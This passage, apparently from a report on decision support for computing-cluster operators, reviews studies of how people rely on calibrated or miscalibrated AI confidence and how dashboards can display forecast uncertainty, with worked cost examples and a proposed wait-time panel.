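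Exaggeration also fails when users have different stakes. Suppose the true probability of a shortage is 0.2 and the tool shows 0.5. A service owner whose threshold for acting is 0.1 would act either way. Another owner, who can pay $400 to avoid a $1,000 loss, has a threshold of 0.4 and should wait, because waiting costs $200 on average. The inflated number would lead this owner to act, which costs $200 more on average than waiting. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead people and call it unsuitable for practical use at present. They didn't test experts, and their participants couldn't discover the exaggeration because they never learned which answers were right.

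Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, got the opposite result. They asked 126 people to identify American cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence varied by group.

| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
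| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People over-relied on the AI more when its stated confidence was too high and under-relied on it more when its stated confidence was too low, but reported trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Most people in the two miscalibrated groups didn't notice that the stated confidence was inaccurate. People working alone on these photographs were right 65% of the time, so the AI's advantage was small, which may explain why overstating its confidence did harm here.

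In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too low, accurate or too high, and showed them the correct answers during ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem, but they also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. With overstated confidence, the adoption rate fell from 70% to 46%, and the gain in accuracy was still only 8 points. This suggests correcting a forecasting tool's probabilities before cluster operators see them, since a warning that they are too high may lead operators to reject good forecasts as well.

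### A correction for how people weigh probabilities

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested how correcting stated confidence affects what people do. They recruited 150 Americans for a task about rain and 175 for one about loans, and gave each person 20 cases.

In the rain task, participants saw the probability of rain predicted by a neural network, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan task, they rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could revise their rating before learning the outcome. They also rated their trust in the model after each case.

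The researchers compared five versions, each with its own group of 30 people for rain or 35 for loans:

- the network's original probabilities;
- calibrated probabilities;
- calibrated probabilities with a correction for how people weigh them;
- the original probabilities with the same correction;
- the corrected, calibrated probabilities, but with outcomes chosen at random.

The correction comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. It holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The usual formula for the weight of a probability *p* is

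*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, a value from an earlier survey of Americans, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. The correction reverses this, so the display would have to show 97% to make people respond as if an event had a 90% chance. The approximate formula that Nizri and colleagues used gives 99.8% instead, and for a calibrated 95% it gives slightly more than 100%.

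Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between people's ratings and the predictions. When calibration and the correction were combined, the correlation was significantly higher than with any other version, except in the loan task, where it was not significantly higher than with the correction alone. Reported trust didn't differ significantly among the four versions with real outcomes.

Calibration may have had little effect because the original network was already fairly well calibrated. Its average calibration error was about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, which would be hard to notice in 20 cases. Calibrating a tool with larger errors might have had a clearer effect.

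A higher correlation also doesn't mean better decisions. The administrator with the Thursday deadline should rent machines once the probability of missing it exceeds 20%. If the probability is 25%, the correction displays 19%, and an administrator who compares that number with the threshold will wrongly wait. The correction therefore harms people who calculate with the displayed probability, though it might help those who go by feel.

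### When people adopt the tool's confidence

An operator choosing between a forecast and their own judgment also needs to know how reliable that judgment is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that working with an AI can distort how people assess their own reliability. They gave 270 online participants three rounds of 40 income predictions, with an AI taking part only in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants on their own were right 64% of the time.

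During the second round, people's average confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's, while their accuracy didn't change significantly. Their confidence stayed closer to the AI's in the third round, when they worked without it. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or decided while they watched. The effect was weaker for people who were told after each answer whether they were right. No group worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain part of the change.

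In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. Moving toward the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration tended to reject more of its advice, both correct and wrong, and end up less accurate. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the change in confidence caused the errors.

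People who are more confident in their own answers can be more likely to ignore a tool. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds of adopting conflicting advice fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence in a first answer. For someone with an even chance of adopting the advice, one point would lower that chance to 37%. After seeing the AI's answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, although they had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time. An AI's stated confidence may not be enough to overcome this. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), it did not strongly predict when people switched to an AI's answer in a question-answering task.

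People can also learn useful caution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 online novices judged the probability that images showed a type of white blood cell that can indicate cancer. They practiced first with the correct answers, then with a model that was right about 94% of the time, and finally worked alone. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted type.

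Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in every group, with no clear difference between groups. The novices had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells were hard to judge.

These results make a log of overrides harder to interpret. Even if an engineer records a choice before seeing the day's forecast, months of working with the tool may have changed how confident the engineer feels in that choice. A record of how often the engineer's first choices turn out right is a better guide to how far to trust them than the engineer's confidence.

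### Learning to reinterpret a biased tool

With quick feedback, people can learn to correct for a tool's bias themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants 50 short animations of colored dots. After each one, participants saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out if it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge the answer.

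The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the meaning of its confidence differed.

| Stated confidence | When the AI was probably right | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to adjust for confidence that was too high or too low almost equally well, but they found it much harder to adjust for reversed confidence. In the group shown reversed confidence, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

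Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. If the AI's stated confidence is *c*, the participant believes it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Both change after each answer, in proportion to how surprising the result was. At the average starting values, people took a stated confidence of 90% to mean about an 89% chance that the AI was right. With the average learning rates for the overconfident AI, one wrong answer at 90% lowers that belief to 82%, and one right answer then raises it to 88%.

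The task was much easier than judging a real forecast. Under the study's formulas, the AI in the standard group was right about 96% of the time when its stated confidence was 60%, and about 4% of the time when it was 40%. Participants only had to find the right cut-off, while an operator may have to discover that forecasts stated with 95% confidence are right only 90% of the time.

### How few misses an operator sees

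Participants in that experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes. An operator who checks one forecast with a 95% upper bound each working day would take about two years to see that many.

| Outcomes seen | Time needed | Expected misses if coverage is 95% | Expected misses if coverage is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 weeks | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 10 weeks | 2.5 | 5 |
| 150 | 30 weeks | 7.5 | 15 |
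| 500 | 100 weeks | 25 | 50 |

If outcomes are independent, a tool with true 95% coverage will produce five or more misses in the first ten weeks about 10% of the time. A tool with only 90% coverage will produce two or fewer in the same period about 11% of the time, so it can appear to have 95% coverage. The operator needs roughly 150 outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the lower coverage with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A planner who forecasts demand once a quarter would need more than 37 years to collect that many.

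Wait-time forecasts give operators far more outcomes to judge them by. At 420 jobs a day, the average on Polaris, bounds that hold 95% of the time would miss for about 21 jobs daily. But operators can learn from these outcomes only if they see them, and near-identical jobs submitted in one burst provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated jobs.

Delay also biases what operators remember. A forecast that a job will wait at most 24 hours can prove right within minutes, but it can't prove wrong until the next day. During a sudden backlog, the first results will therefore all be successes. In the experiment, by contrast, right and wrong answers became known equally fast.

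When an operator acts on an alert and no shortage follows, it can be hard to tell whether the action prevented one or the alert was wrong. An operator who counts every such case as a false alarm will trust the tool less, even if its alerts helped prevent shortages. To avoid this, someone has to check those cases against the logs and tell the operator what they found.

The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect operators to correct a subtle bias from memory. It's safer for the center to correct the probabilities itself, using logged outcomes. It should announce each correction, because an engineer who has learned to treat a stated 90% as 70% may otherwise discount the corrected 70% too. Zhang and colleagues also note that frequent updates can confuse people even when the updates improve a model's overall performance.

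### Ignoring alarms and doubting silence

Research on alarms distinguishes between responding when an alarm sounds, called compliance, and taking silence to mean that all is well. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses "reliance" only for the second behavior, rather than for following a tool in general. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers usually measure reliance by how often people leave the automation alone when it gives no alert.

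An engineer can doubt a tool's alerts and still rely on it when there is no alert. In the earlier example, only 27% of the shortage alerts are right, but 99.8% of the days without an alert pass without a shortage. The false alerts are a reason to examine each alert more carefully. But an engineer who lost patience with them and started checking capacity by hand on every day without an alert would make 933 checks over 1,000 days to find two shortages.

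Designers often set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. The resulting false alarms can make people respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

The best evidence from trained staff comes from hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some staff switched alarms off, and some ignored them, including ones that could have signaled a patient getting worse. On-call engineers also face repeated interruptions, but they may have to wait until the next day to see whether a forecast shortage is real, whereas a nurse can usually check a patient at once.

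Studies of drivers have mixed results on how much the false-alarm rate matters. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings in both the high- and low-reliability conditions. It cites some simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which compliance stayed about the same. In one earlier study, drivers benefited from false alarms because those who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

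The timing of a warning affects how often it turns out false. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that an early alert leaves more time for the danger to disappear, and that false alerts can damage a system's credibility. Similarly, a workload alert issued two days before an expected shortage gives the operator more time to respond, but it also leaves more time for jobs to finish early or users to cancel them, which may prevent the shortage.

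Reducing errors doesn't remove the problem of misplaced trust. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and are more likely to when automation is highly reliable. In one study it describes, people caught more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but still caught fewer than people doing the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* similarly reports that operators of systems that fail about once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. If a forecasting tool misses one shortage a year, a team can usually trust that no warning means no shortage, but the team may be slow to notice when the tool's data feed has stopped. An automatic check of the feed would be more dependable than asking people to stay alert.

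### Recovery after confident errors

One run of errors can affect trust long after a tool is working normally again. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had online participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered each of 60 questions correctly. Participants saw the AI's confidence before betting and the result afterwards. One group saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI got wrong with high confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. Other groups saw between one and nine such errors, or none.

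| Confident errors | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Right about the AI, to question 40 | Right about the AI, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After the AI made five errors, people regained almost the same ability to tell when it was right as the group that saw no errors, but they kept betting less. Each bet could win or lose the same amount, so someone who was right 90% of the time should have bet the full 10 cents.

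After five correct answers given with low confidence, people earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 with no such episode. Mistrust also spread from one type of question to another. When the errors concerned only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents for that type of question and by 0.53 cents for the other. An operator who sees a tool's wait-time forecasts fail might similarly lose trust in workload forecasts on the same dashboard, even if a different model produces them.

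These results seem to conflict with the fast learning in the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers. People may have learned quickly there because the AI's bias never changed, so each answer helped them understand it. After a sudden, temporary failure, people don't know whether it will happen again, so some caution is reasonable. The betting session lasted less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether mistrust lasts for weeks.

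*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that seeing outcomes generally raised people's trust over time. But when people trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done, they trusted it less on the next task and made more errors themselves. According to *Understanding Is Key*, operators are more likely to stop using automation if its mistake creates extra problems when they are already overloaded, but they may keep using unreliable automation when they can't manage by hand.

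A cluster can easily produce a run of misses like the one that did lasting damage to trust in the betting game. When a backlog begins suddenly, a forecast based on past waits may give dozens of jobs an upper bound that is far too low. An operator who counts each miss separately will judge the tool too harshly, because they all have one cause. A report after the incident should therefore count the backlog as one event and explain its cause. It can also include whether the cause has been fixed, and later updates can add how many forecasts have held since then. No study has tested whether such reports restore operators' trust sooner, but they would at least give operators better evidence than their memory of the incident.

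## Showing uncertainty on a dashboard

The way a dashboard displays a forecast can change what an operator does. The experiments on this mostly tested bus riders, students and people recruited online, and none tested operators of computing clusters. The closest example is a dashboard at the software company Adobe. Its designers worked with the owners of cloud services but did not measure how often the owners followed the dashboard's advice.

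### Six displays of one forecast

Suppose a job's forecast wait has a median of two hours and a 0.9 quantile of nine hours.

| Display | What the operator sees | Decision it makes easy | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | "2 hours" | Ranking many jobs by expected wait | The job will start in two hours |
| Range | "27 minutes to 9 hours" (an 80% interval) | Preparing for an early or a late start | Waits outside the range are impossible |
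| Shaded band | A chart of forecast waits by time of submission, with a band from 27 minutes to 9 hours above the present time | Choosing when to submit | A deadline is safe only if it lies outside the band |
| Cumulative curve | A line that passes 50% at two hours and 90% at nine | Finding the chance of a start by any deadline | The queue is growing |
| Equally likely dots | 20 dots on a time axis: ten up to two hours, eight from two to nine, two beyond nine | Finding the same chance by counting | Each dot is a job in the queue |
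| Sentence of frequencies | "Of 20 jobs like this, 18 start within nine hours" | A decision with a threshold near one in ten | The job will almost certainly start in time, whatever the deadline |

Researchers have documented some of these problems. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) warn that a single number can give a false sense of precision. They also describe readers of weather forecasts who saw a range for the day's high temperature and mistook its lower end for the day's low. The misreadings listed for the cumulative curve and the dots, however, are guesses that a designer should test.

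Suppose the administrator, who should rent cloud machines once the chance of missing a deadline exceeds 20%, has two jobs with this forecast. The first can wait four hours and the second seven, and the chance of a longer wait is 28% for the first and 14% for the second. The administrator should therefore rent machines for the first job and leave the second in the queue. An administrator who relied on the single number would leave both in the queue, and one who relied on the nine-hour end of the range would rent for both. With the dots, the administrator can count six beyond four hours (30%) and three beyond seven (15%), and get both decisions right. A range would also work if it ended at the 0.8 quantile, about 5 hours 20 minutes here.

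### Estimating chances from dots

Waiting for a bus is much like waiting in a queue. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed the dot display for OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals. They placed 20 dots at evenly spaced quantiles of the forecast, so each dot represents a 5% chance.

In their experiment, 541 people, nine in ten of whom used the app, estimated chances such as whether a bus would come within ten minutes. Each person used four displays: 20 dots, 100 dots, 50 thin stripes, and a smooth curve that was highest at the most likely times. When the true chance was 50%, the standard deviation of people's estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the curve or 100 dots, and 16 with the stripes.

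This is probably because people can recognize up to about five objects without counting them. Few stacks are taller than that with 20 dots, but with 100 dots people seem to judge the area instead of counting, as they do with the hump. People were also more confident in their estimates with 20 dots, and only with that display did more confident people tend to be more accurate. But they rated the dots less attractive than the hump, at 43 out of 100 compared with 66.

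An early design put the predicted arrival time at the right-hand edge of the screen, where riders could read it and ignore the uncertainty. Kay and colleagues moved the number onto the distribution. A wait-time panel could likewise print "2 hours" among the dots that show the distribution.

A small minority of riders did not want to see any uncertainty. Five feared that seeing it would make them responsible for a missed bus, which they could otherwise blame on the app. An engineer who is held responsible for outages may prefer a single number for the same reason.

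### Decisions and practice

*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) points out that people can read a display accurately and still make a poor decision. Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions directly by asking 408 people to choose when to arrive at a bus stop. Participants earned coins for time spent at an activity before the bus and at their destination, and lost coins for time waiting at the stop. Each person used one of ten displays to make up to 40 choices, and saw after each one whether they had caught the bus. The researchers scored each choice by its expected earnings as a share of the highest possible expected earnings, so luck didn't affect the score.

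By the last trial, people who saw 50 dots scored 97% on average, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their scores also varied less from choice to choice, with a standard deviation of about 3 points instead of 7. The cumulative display, a falling curve that showed the chance of still catching the bus at each arrival time, did nearly as well. Ranges and smooth hump-shaped curves did worse than either.

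How well sentences worked depended on the probability they used. Each sentence gave a time and the chance that the bus would come then or later. Sentences with a 60% or 99% chance worked almost as well as 20 dots, but those with 85% were hardly better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues see no reason to expect that 60% or 99% would always beat 85%, because the best choice depends on the consequences of missing the bus. Their participants faced the same consequences in all 40 trials. Jobs on a cluster have different deadlines and different consequences for missing them, so a sentence with one fixed probability would probably work less well for an operator.

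Practice did not remove the differences between displays. Scores with dots and the cumulative curve improved by about 5 points over the 40 trials, while scores with the single number and the 85% sentence barely changed, even though those groups also saw their outcomes. People can apparently learn from outcomes only if the display gives them something to adjust. The session lasted about ten minutes, so months of practice might have a different effect.

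Studies disagree about how well people can use cumulative curves, and practice may help explain why. An older study that Kay and colleagues cite found the curves unfamiliar and hard to use without training, but they ranked near the top in the bus experiment. The tasks also differed. People in the older study had particular trouble finding an average, which isn't marked on a cumulative curve, while bus riders needed the chance of being in time, which they could read directly. An operator with a deadline also needs to know the chance of meeting it.

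The best number of dots is less clear. Twenty dots gave more precise estimates than 100 in the first experiment, but 50 led to slightly better decisions than 20 in the second. Neither experiment compared all three. Twenty dots are enough for the administrator's threshold of 20%. For a threshold of 2%, only one dot in 50 would represent that probability, so the panel should print the 0.98 quantile instead.

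### Trust after large errors

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, reported that showing uncertainty led to better decisions and reduced the harm from inaccurate forecasts. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives detailed results for such an experiment. Students played a manager who decides each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in game money, and not salting cost $6,000 if it froze, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing exceeded one in six, or about 17%.

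All 284 students in the analysis saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and another saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A third saw only the temperature, and a fourth received a recommendation instead of the chance of freezing. The game lasted 120 days, and the forecasts were off by 3.3°F on average in one half and by twice as much in the other.

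The table covers students who began with the more accurate half. Avoidable cost is the expected daily cost of their decisions minus the expected daily cost under the best policy.

| Forecast | Avoidable cost, smaller errors | Avoidable cost, larger errors | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| With days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

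Doubling the forecast errors raised the avoidable cost by $382 for students who saw only the temperature, $264 for those who saw percentages, and $231 for those who saw frequencies. A forecast of 31°F looks wrong when the night stays above freezing, but a forecast that gives a 30% chance of freezing doesn't.

Stating the chance as a percentage or as a frequency made no significant difference to decisions or trust in the salting game. Dots also present chances as counts, but their advantage may come partly from extra information. They show the chance for every possible deadline, while the sentence in the salting game gave the chance for only one.

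Displaying the chance of freezing did not persuade students to salt the roads when that chance was low. On days with a 17% to 23% chance, when they should have salted, students left the roads unsalted 65% of the time if they saw percentages, 54% if they saw frequencies and 51% if they saw only the temperature. An administrator may similarly think a 22% chance of missing a deadline is too small to justify renting machines. A panel can address this by printing the threshold beside the forecast, for example "22% chance of missing the deadline; renting is worthwhile above 20%".

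The benefits also depended on which forecasts students saw first. Among students who began with the less accurate forecasts, those who saw uncertainty no longer did significantly better than those who didn't. Students who began with the less accurate forecasts also trusted the accurate ones less, rating them 2.4, while students who saw the accurate ones first rated them 2.9. A center that shows operators a new tool before fixing its worst errors may therefore lose much of the benefit of a good display. Forecast-only mode can prevent this if only the team that maintains the tool sees the early forecasts.

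### Bands and confidence labels since 2025

The newest experiments use charts that look more like an operations dashboard. *Decisions in the Balance* (Matzen, Stites and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people saw uncertain wind forecasts and decided whether to switch off an electrical circuit to prevent a wildfire. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports that people in such tasks acted more cautiously when a shaded band covered 95% of outcomes than when it covered 50%. Experienced grid operators responded to the different displays much as other people did, but they tolerated far less risk. Cluster operators may likewise respond to displays much as other people do but act at a different probability.

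People may simply act whenever the band crosses the danger line. With a 50% band, whose upper edge is the 0.75 quantile, they would act when the chance of danger exceeds 25%, and with a 95% band, when it exceeds 2.5%. The designer's choice of band can therefore unintentionally set the operator's threshold. A band from the 0.2 to the 0.8 quantile, which covers 60% of outcomes, would match the administrator's threshold of 20%.

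Fygenson and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a label for the forecaster's confidence to a chart with a 50% band. In their first experiment, 296 people each judged 36 wind forecasts. Some charts had a label reading "low" or "high", and others had none. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct choice, paid 2 cents to switch the circuit off, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind exceeded the limit. Switching off was therefore worthwhile when the chance of exceeding the limit was above 35%.

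The "low" label made people more likely to switch the circuit off when that chance was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. Both changes lowered their expected pay, because outcomes in the game followed the displayed chances regardless of the label. The "high" label had little effect except at 95%, where it made people slightly more likely to switch the circuit off. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain about Uncertainty*, had earlier found that members of the public use such labels when making decisions.

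Two further experiments, with more than 300 people each, compared written labels with colors, blur and transparency. Colors affected decisions much as words did, but people associated red, yellow and green with danger more than with uncertainty. A dark blurred edge around the band made people especially cautious at low probabilities. People did not consistently make different decisions at the "medium" level than at "high".

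### Adobe's dashboard for right-sizing

*Designing an Interactive Dashboard for Automated Cloud Resource Management* (Malik and Mahadik, 2020) describes how Adobe researchers tried to make right-sizing advice acceptable to the people responsible for cloud services. They first tested the advice with six teams that together owned 20 applications. The teams saw charts of the processors and memory they had allocated and used, along with the recommended allocation.

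The application owners hesitated to follow the advice because they did not understand how their applications used their allocated resources, and they feared that a smaller allocation would slow the applications down. The researchers spent about six months developing a dashboard called AutoCRM with engineering teams and project managers, and used the feedback to identify seven design needs.

| Design need | What the designers did |
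|---|---|
| Add automation in stages | Let owners apply recommendations by hand, although full automation was possible |
| Find out what users need | Recommended somewhat more capacity than the calculated optimum, as a margin for error |
| Make the system accountable | Logged every change and let owners undo it |
| Match automation to the available data | Allowed at most one change a day, because usage data arrived a day late |
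| Explain where possible | Showed the gap between allocated and used resources |
| Build trust through simulation | Showed what the allocation would have been under the recommended setting |
| Provide suitable controls | Replaced a manual choice of processors with a calculated one |

In the final version, owners could view up to six months of past use or choose their own dates. A sidebar showed the recommended setting, with its projected cost and utilization next to the current figures. The processor chart plotted past allocation, actual use and the simulated allocation as separate lines. An owner could check whether the simulated allocation would have stayed above actual use during last month's peak, then press "Apply", and later "Undo" if something went wrong. Google's Autopilot similarly displayed the limits it would have set.

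The last design need came from two failed designs. At first, the algorithm recommended only how many containers (separate copies of the program) to run, and owners chose the total number of processors with a slider. Most owners left the slider at its preset value, although the designers had expected them to try different amounts, see the effect on cost and utilization, and gain trust in the tool. The designers then replaced the slider with projected utilization for the five nearest settings, but owners found this crowded and confusing. Finally, the designers had the software calculate the best number of processors.

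Both versions probably failed because they left owners to make the decision they wanted the tool to make for them. An owner who doesn't know how many processors an application needs can't easily judge where to set a slider, and five projections make the choice harder unless the owner knows how much risk to accept. Capacity planners have asked for tools they can query themselves, but they were planning purchases and knew which alternatives they wanted to compare.

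Malik and Mahadik report that the simulation made owners more comfortable with reducing their allocation. They left measuring adoption to future work, so their report doesn't include how many owners pressed "Apply" or whether applications slowed down afterwards. They also don't describe any range around the forecast. Owners saw the margin for error only as a somewhat larger recommendation, so they couldn't judge whether the margin was large enough.

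### A specification for a wait-time panel

The panel below shows the forecast from the start of this section for a job that a user submits at 14:00 and that must start by 21:00. The administrator's threshold is 20%.

| Item | What the panel shows |
|---|---|
| Quantile tied to the decision | "80% chance of starting by 19:20. Deadline 21:00." Below it, 20 dots on a time axis, with the median marked at 16:00 |
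| Time of last update | "Forecast made at 14:00 from queue data at 13:59" |
| Recent coverage for similar jobs | "163 of the last 200 similar jobs started by their 80% time" |
| Forecasts beside outcomes | One line for each of the last 30 similar jobs, with a tick at its 80% time and a dot at its actual start |
| Mark for an unfamiliar workload | "Only 4 past jobs asked for this many nodes", shown only when it applies |

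The evidence is strongest for showing a quantile matched to each operator's costs, though it is indirect. The bus and wildfire experiments show that decisions change with the probability a designer chooses to display, but they did not test a quantile matched to each person's costs. The operator can enter the cost of renting and the cost of a missed deadline, and the panel can calculate the quantile from them. Kay and colleagues prototyped, but did not test, a "risk slider" that adjusts the predicted time to the risk a rider will accept. It may work better than Adobe's slider because riders know how much a missed bus matters to them. Operators whose costs are uncertain can use the dots instead.

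The evidence for showing the time of the last update comes from users' habits, not an experiment. Experienced riders used it to judge how far to trust OneBusAway. Kay and colleagues left it out of their design because a good model should widen its forecast when data are old. That argument fails if the data feed stops and the model doesn't account for it. A cluster panel should therefore show the time of the last update and hide the forecast once the data are older than a set limit. The limit can be short, since a single burst of submissions can change the queue within minutes.

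**Recent coverage.** None of these experiments tested a display of past coverage. The closest evidence, from the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, suggests correcting poor coverage before displaying it. The panel should show counts as well as a percentage, because 8 out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 160 out of 200. It should include only one job from each burst.

**Outcomes.** In the bus experiment, people with informative displays improved, but every group saw outcomes, so the experiment can't show how much seeing them contributed. Adobe's owners valued seeing their allocation next to actual use, but that chart didn't compare old forecasts with what happened. A panel that makes this comparison should follow the same rules as a coverage check: use the forecast made at submission and include jobs still waiting after their 80% time.

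No experiment here tested a mark for unfamiliar workload. The closest evidence comes from the "low confidence" label, which made people hesitate on both sides of the threshold. A vague warning could therefore lead an administrator to rent machines unnecessarily for one job and fail to rent them for another. The mark should give the reason in words so that the operator can check it, and it should not be red, which people may take to mean a long wait. "High" and "medium" labels seem unnecessary. If the tool can also show the extra uncertainty as a wider spread of dots, it should, because an operator can compare the dots with a deadline.

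## Choosing the wording, timing and defaults of advice

A tool can give only a forecast, such as "the queue will probably exceed six hours", or it can also give advice, such as "move these jobs now". The experiments on how to give advice tested online participants and trivia players, not operators of computing clusters. Studies of clusters have tested how good the advice is and reported engineers' opinions of it, but none has recorded how well operators tell good advice from bad.

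### What an operator can still check

| | "The queue will probably exceed six hours" | "Move these jobs now" |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | How old the data are, how often such forecasts have held, whether the tool missed a known event | The same things, plus the costs, the deadline and whether the other cluster has room |
| Afterwards | Whether waits exceeded six hours | How long the jobs would have waited if they had stayed, which the operator can only estimate |

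Advice combines a forecast with assumptions about costs. Suppose ten jobs have a 30% chance of waiting more than six hours. Moving them costs $200, and a long wait would cost $1,000. The expected loss from leaving them is $300, so the tool advises moving them. But if the research group has just postponed its deadline and a long wait would now cost only $400, the expected loss is $120 and the jobs should stay.

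An operator who sees only "move these jobs now" can't tell that the advice assumes a deadline that has since changed. A longer message would make this clear: "Moving these ten jobs costs $200. If they stay, there is a 30% chance that they will miss Thursday's deadline, which would cost $1,000." The operator can then correct the deadline without rejecting the forecast. The message should also include an expiry time, since the cluster receiving the jobs may be full an hour later.

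### Asking for a judgment first

Dietvorst and colleagues found in their test-score experiments that people who see a tool's number before forming their own view tend to stay close to it. A designer can counter this with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

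Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought.

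Newer evidence comes from the quiz tournaments described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with their stated confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Because every team answered before seeing the AI answers, the tournaments can't show whether this order works better than the reverse.

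Committing to an answer first may also make people defend a mistake. When a team's wrong answer matched one AI's answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. An engineer who has written "no shortage" may likewise treat one tool's agreement as confirmation. Two forecasting tools trained on the same queue records can easily make the same error, so their agreement may add little evidence.

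Writing down a first choice before seeing the advice also takes time. Suppose it takes two minutes of an engineer's time, worth $3, and a mistaken rental of cloud machines costs $1,500. The step pays for itself if it prevents at least one mistake in every 500 decisions. During an outage that costs $1,000 a minute, a two-minute delay costs $2,000, more than the mistaken rental. A center could therefore require a first choice for purchases and large rentals but show the advice immediately in an emergency.

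### Reasons that are quick to check

Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding reasons to advice may therefore not help an operator judge it.

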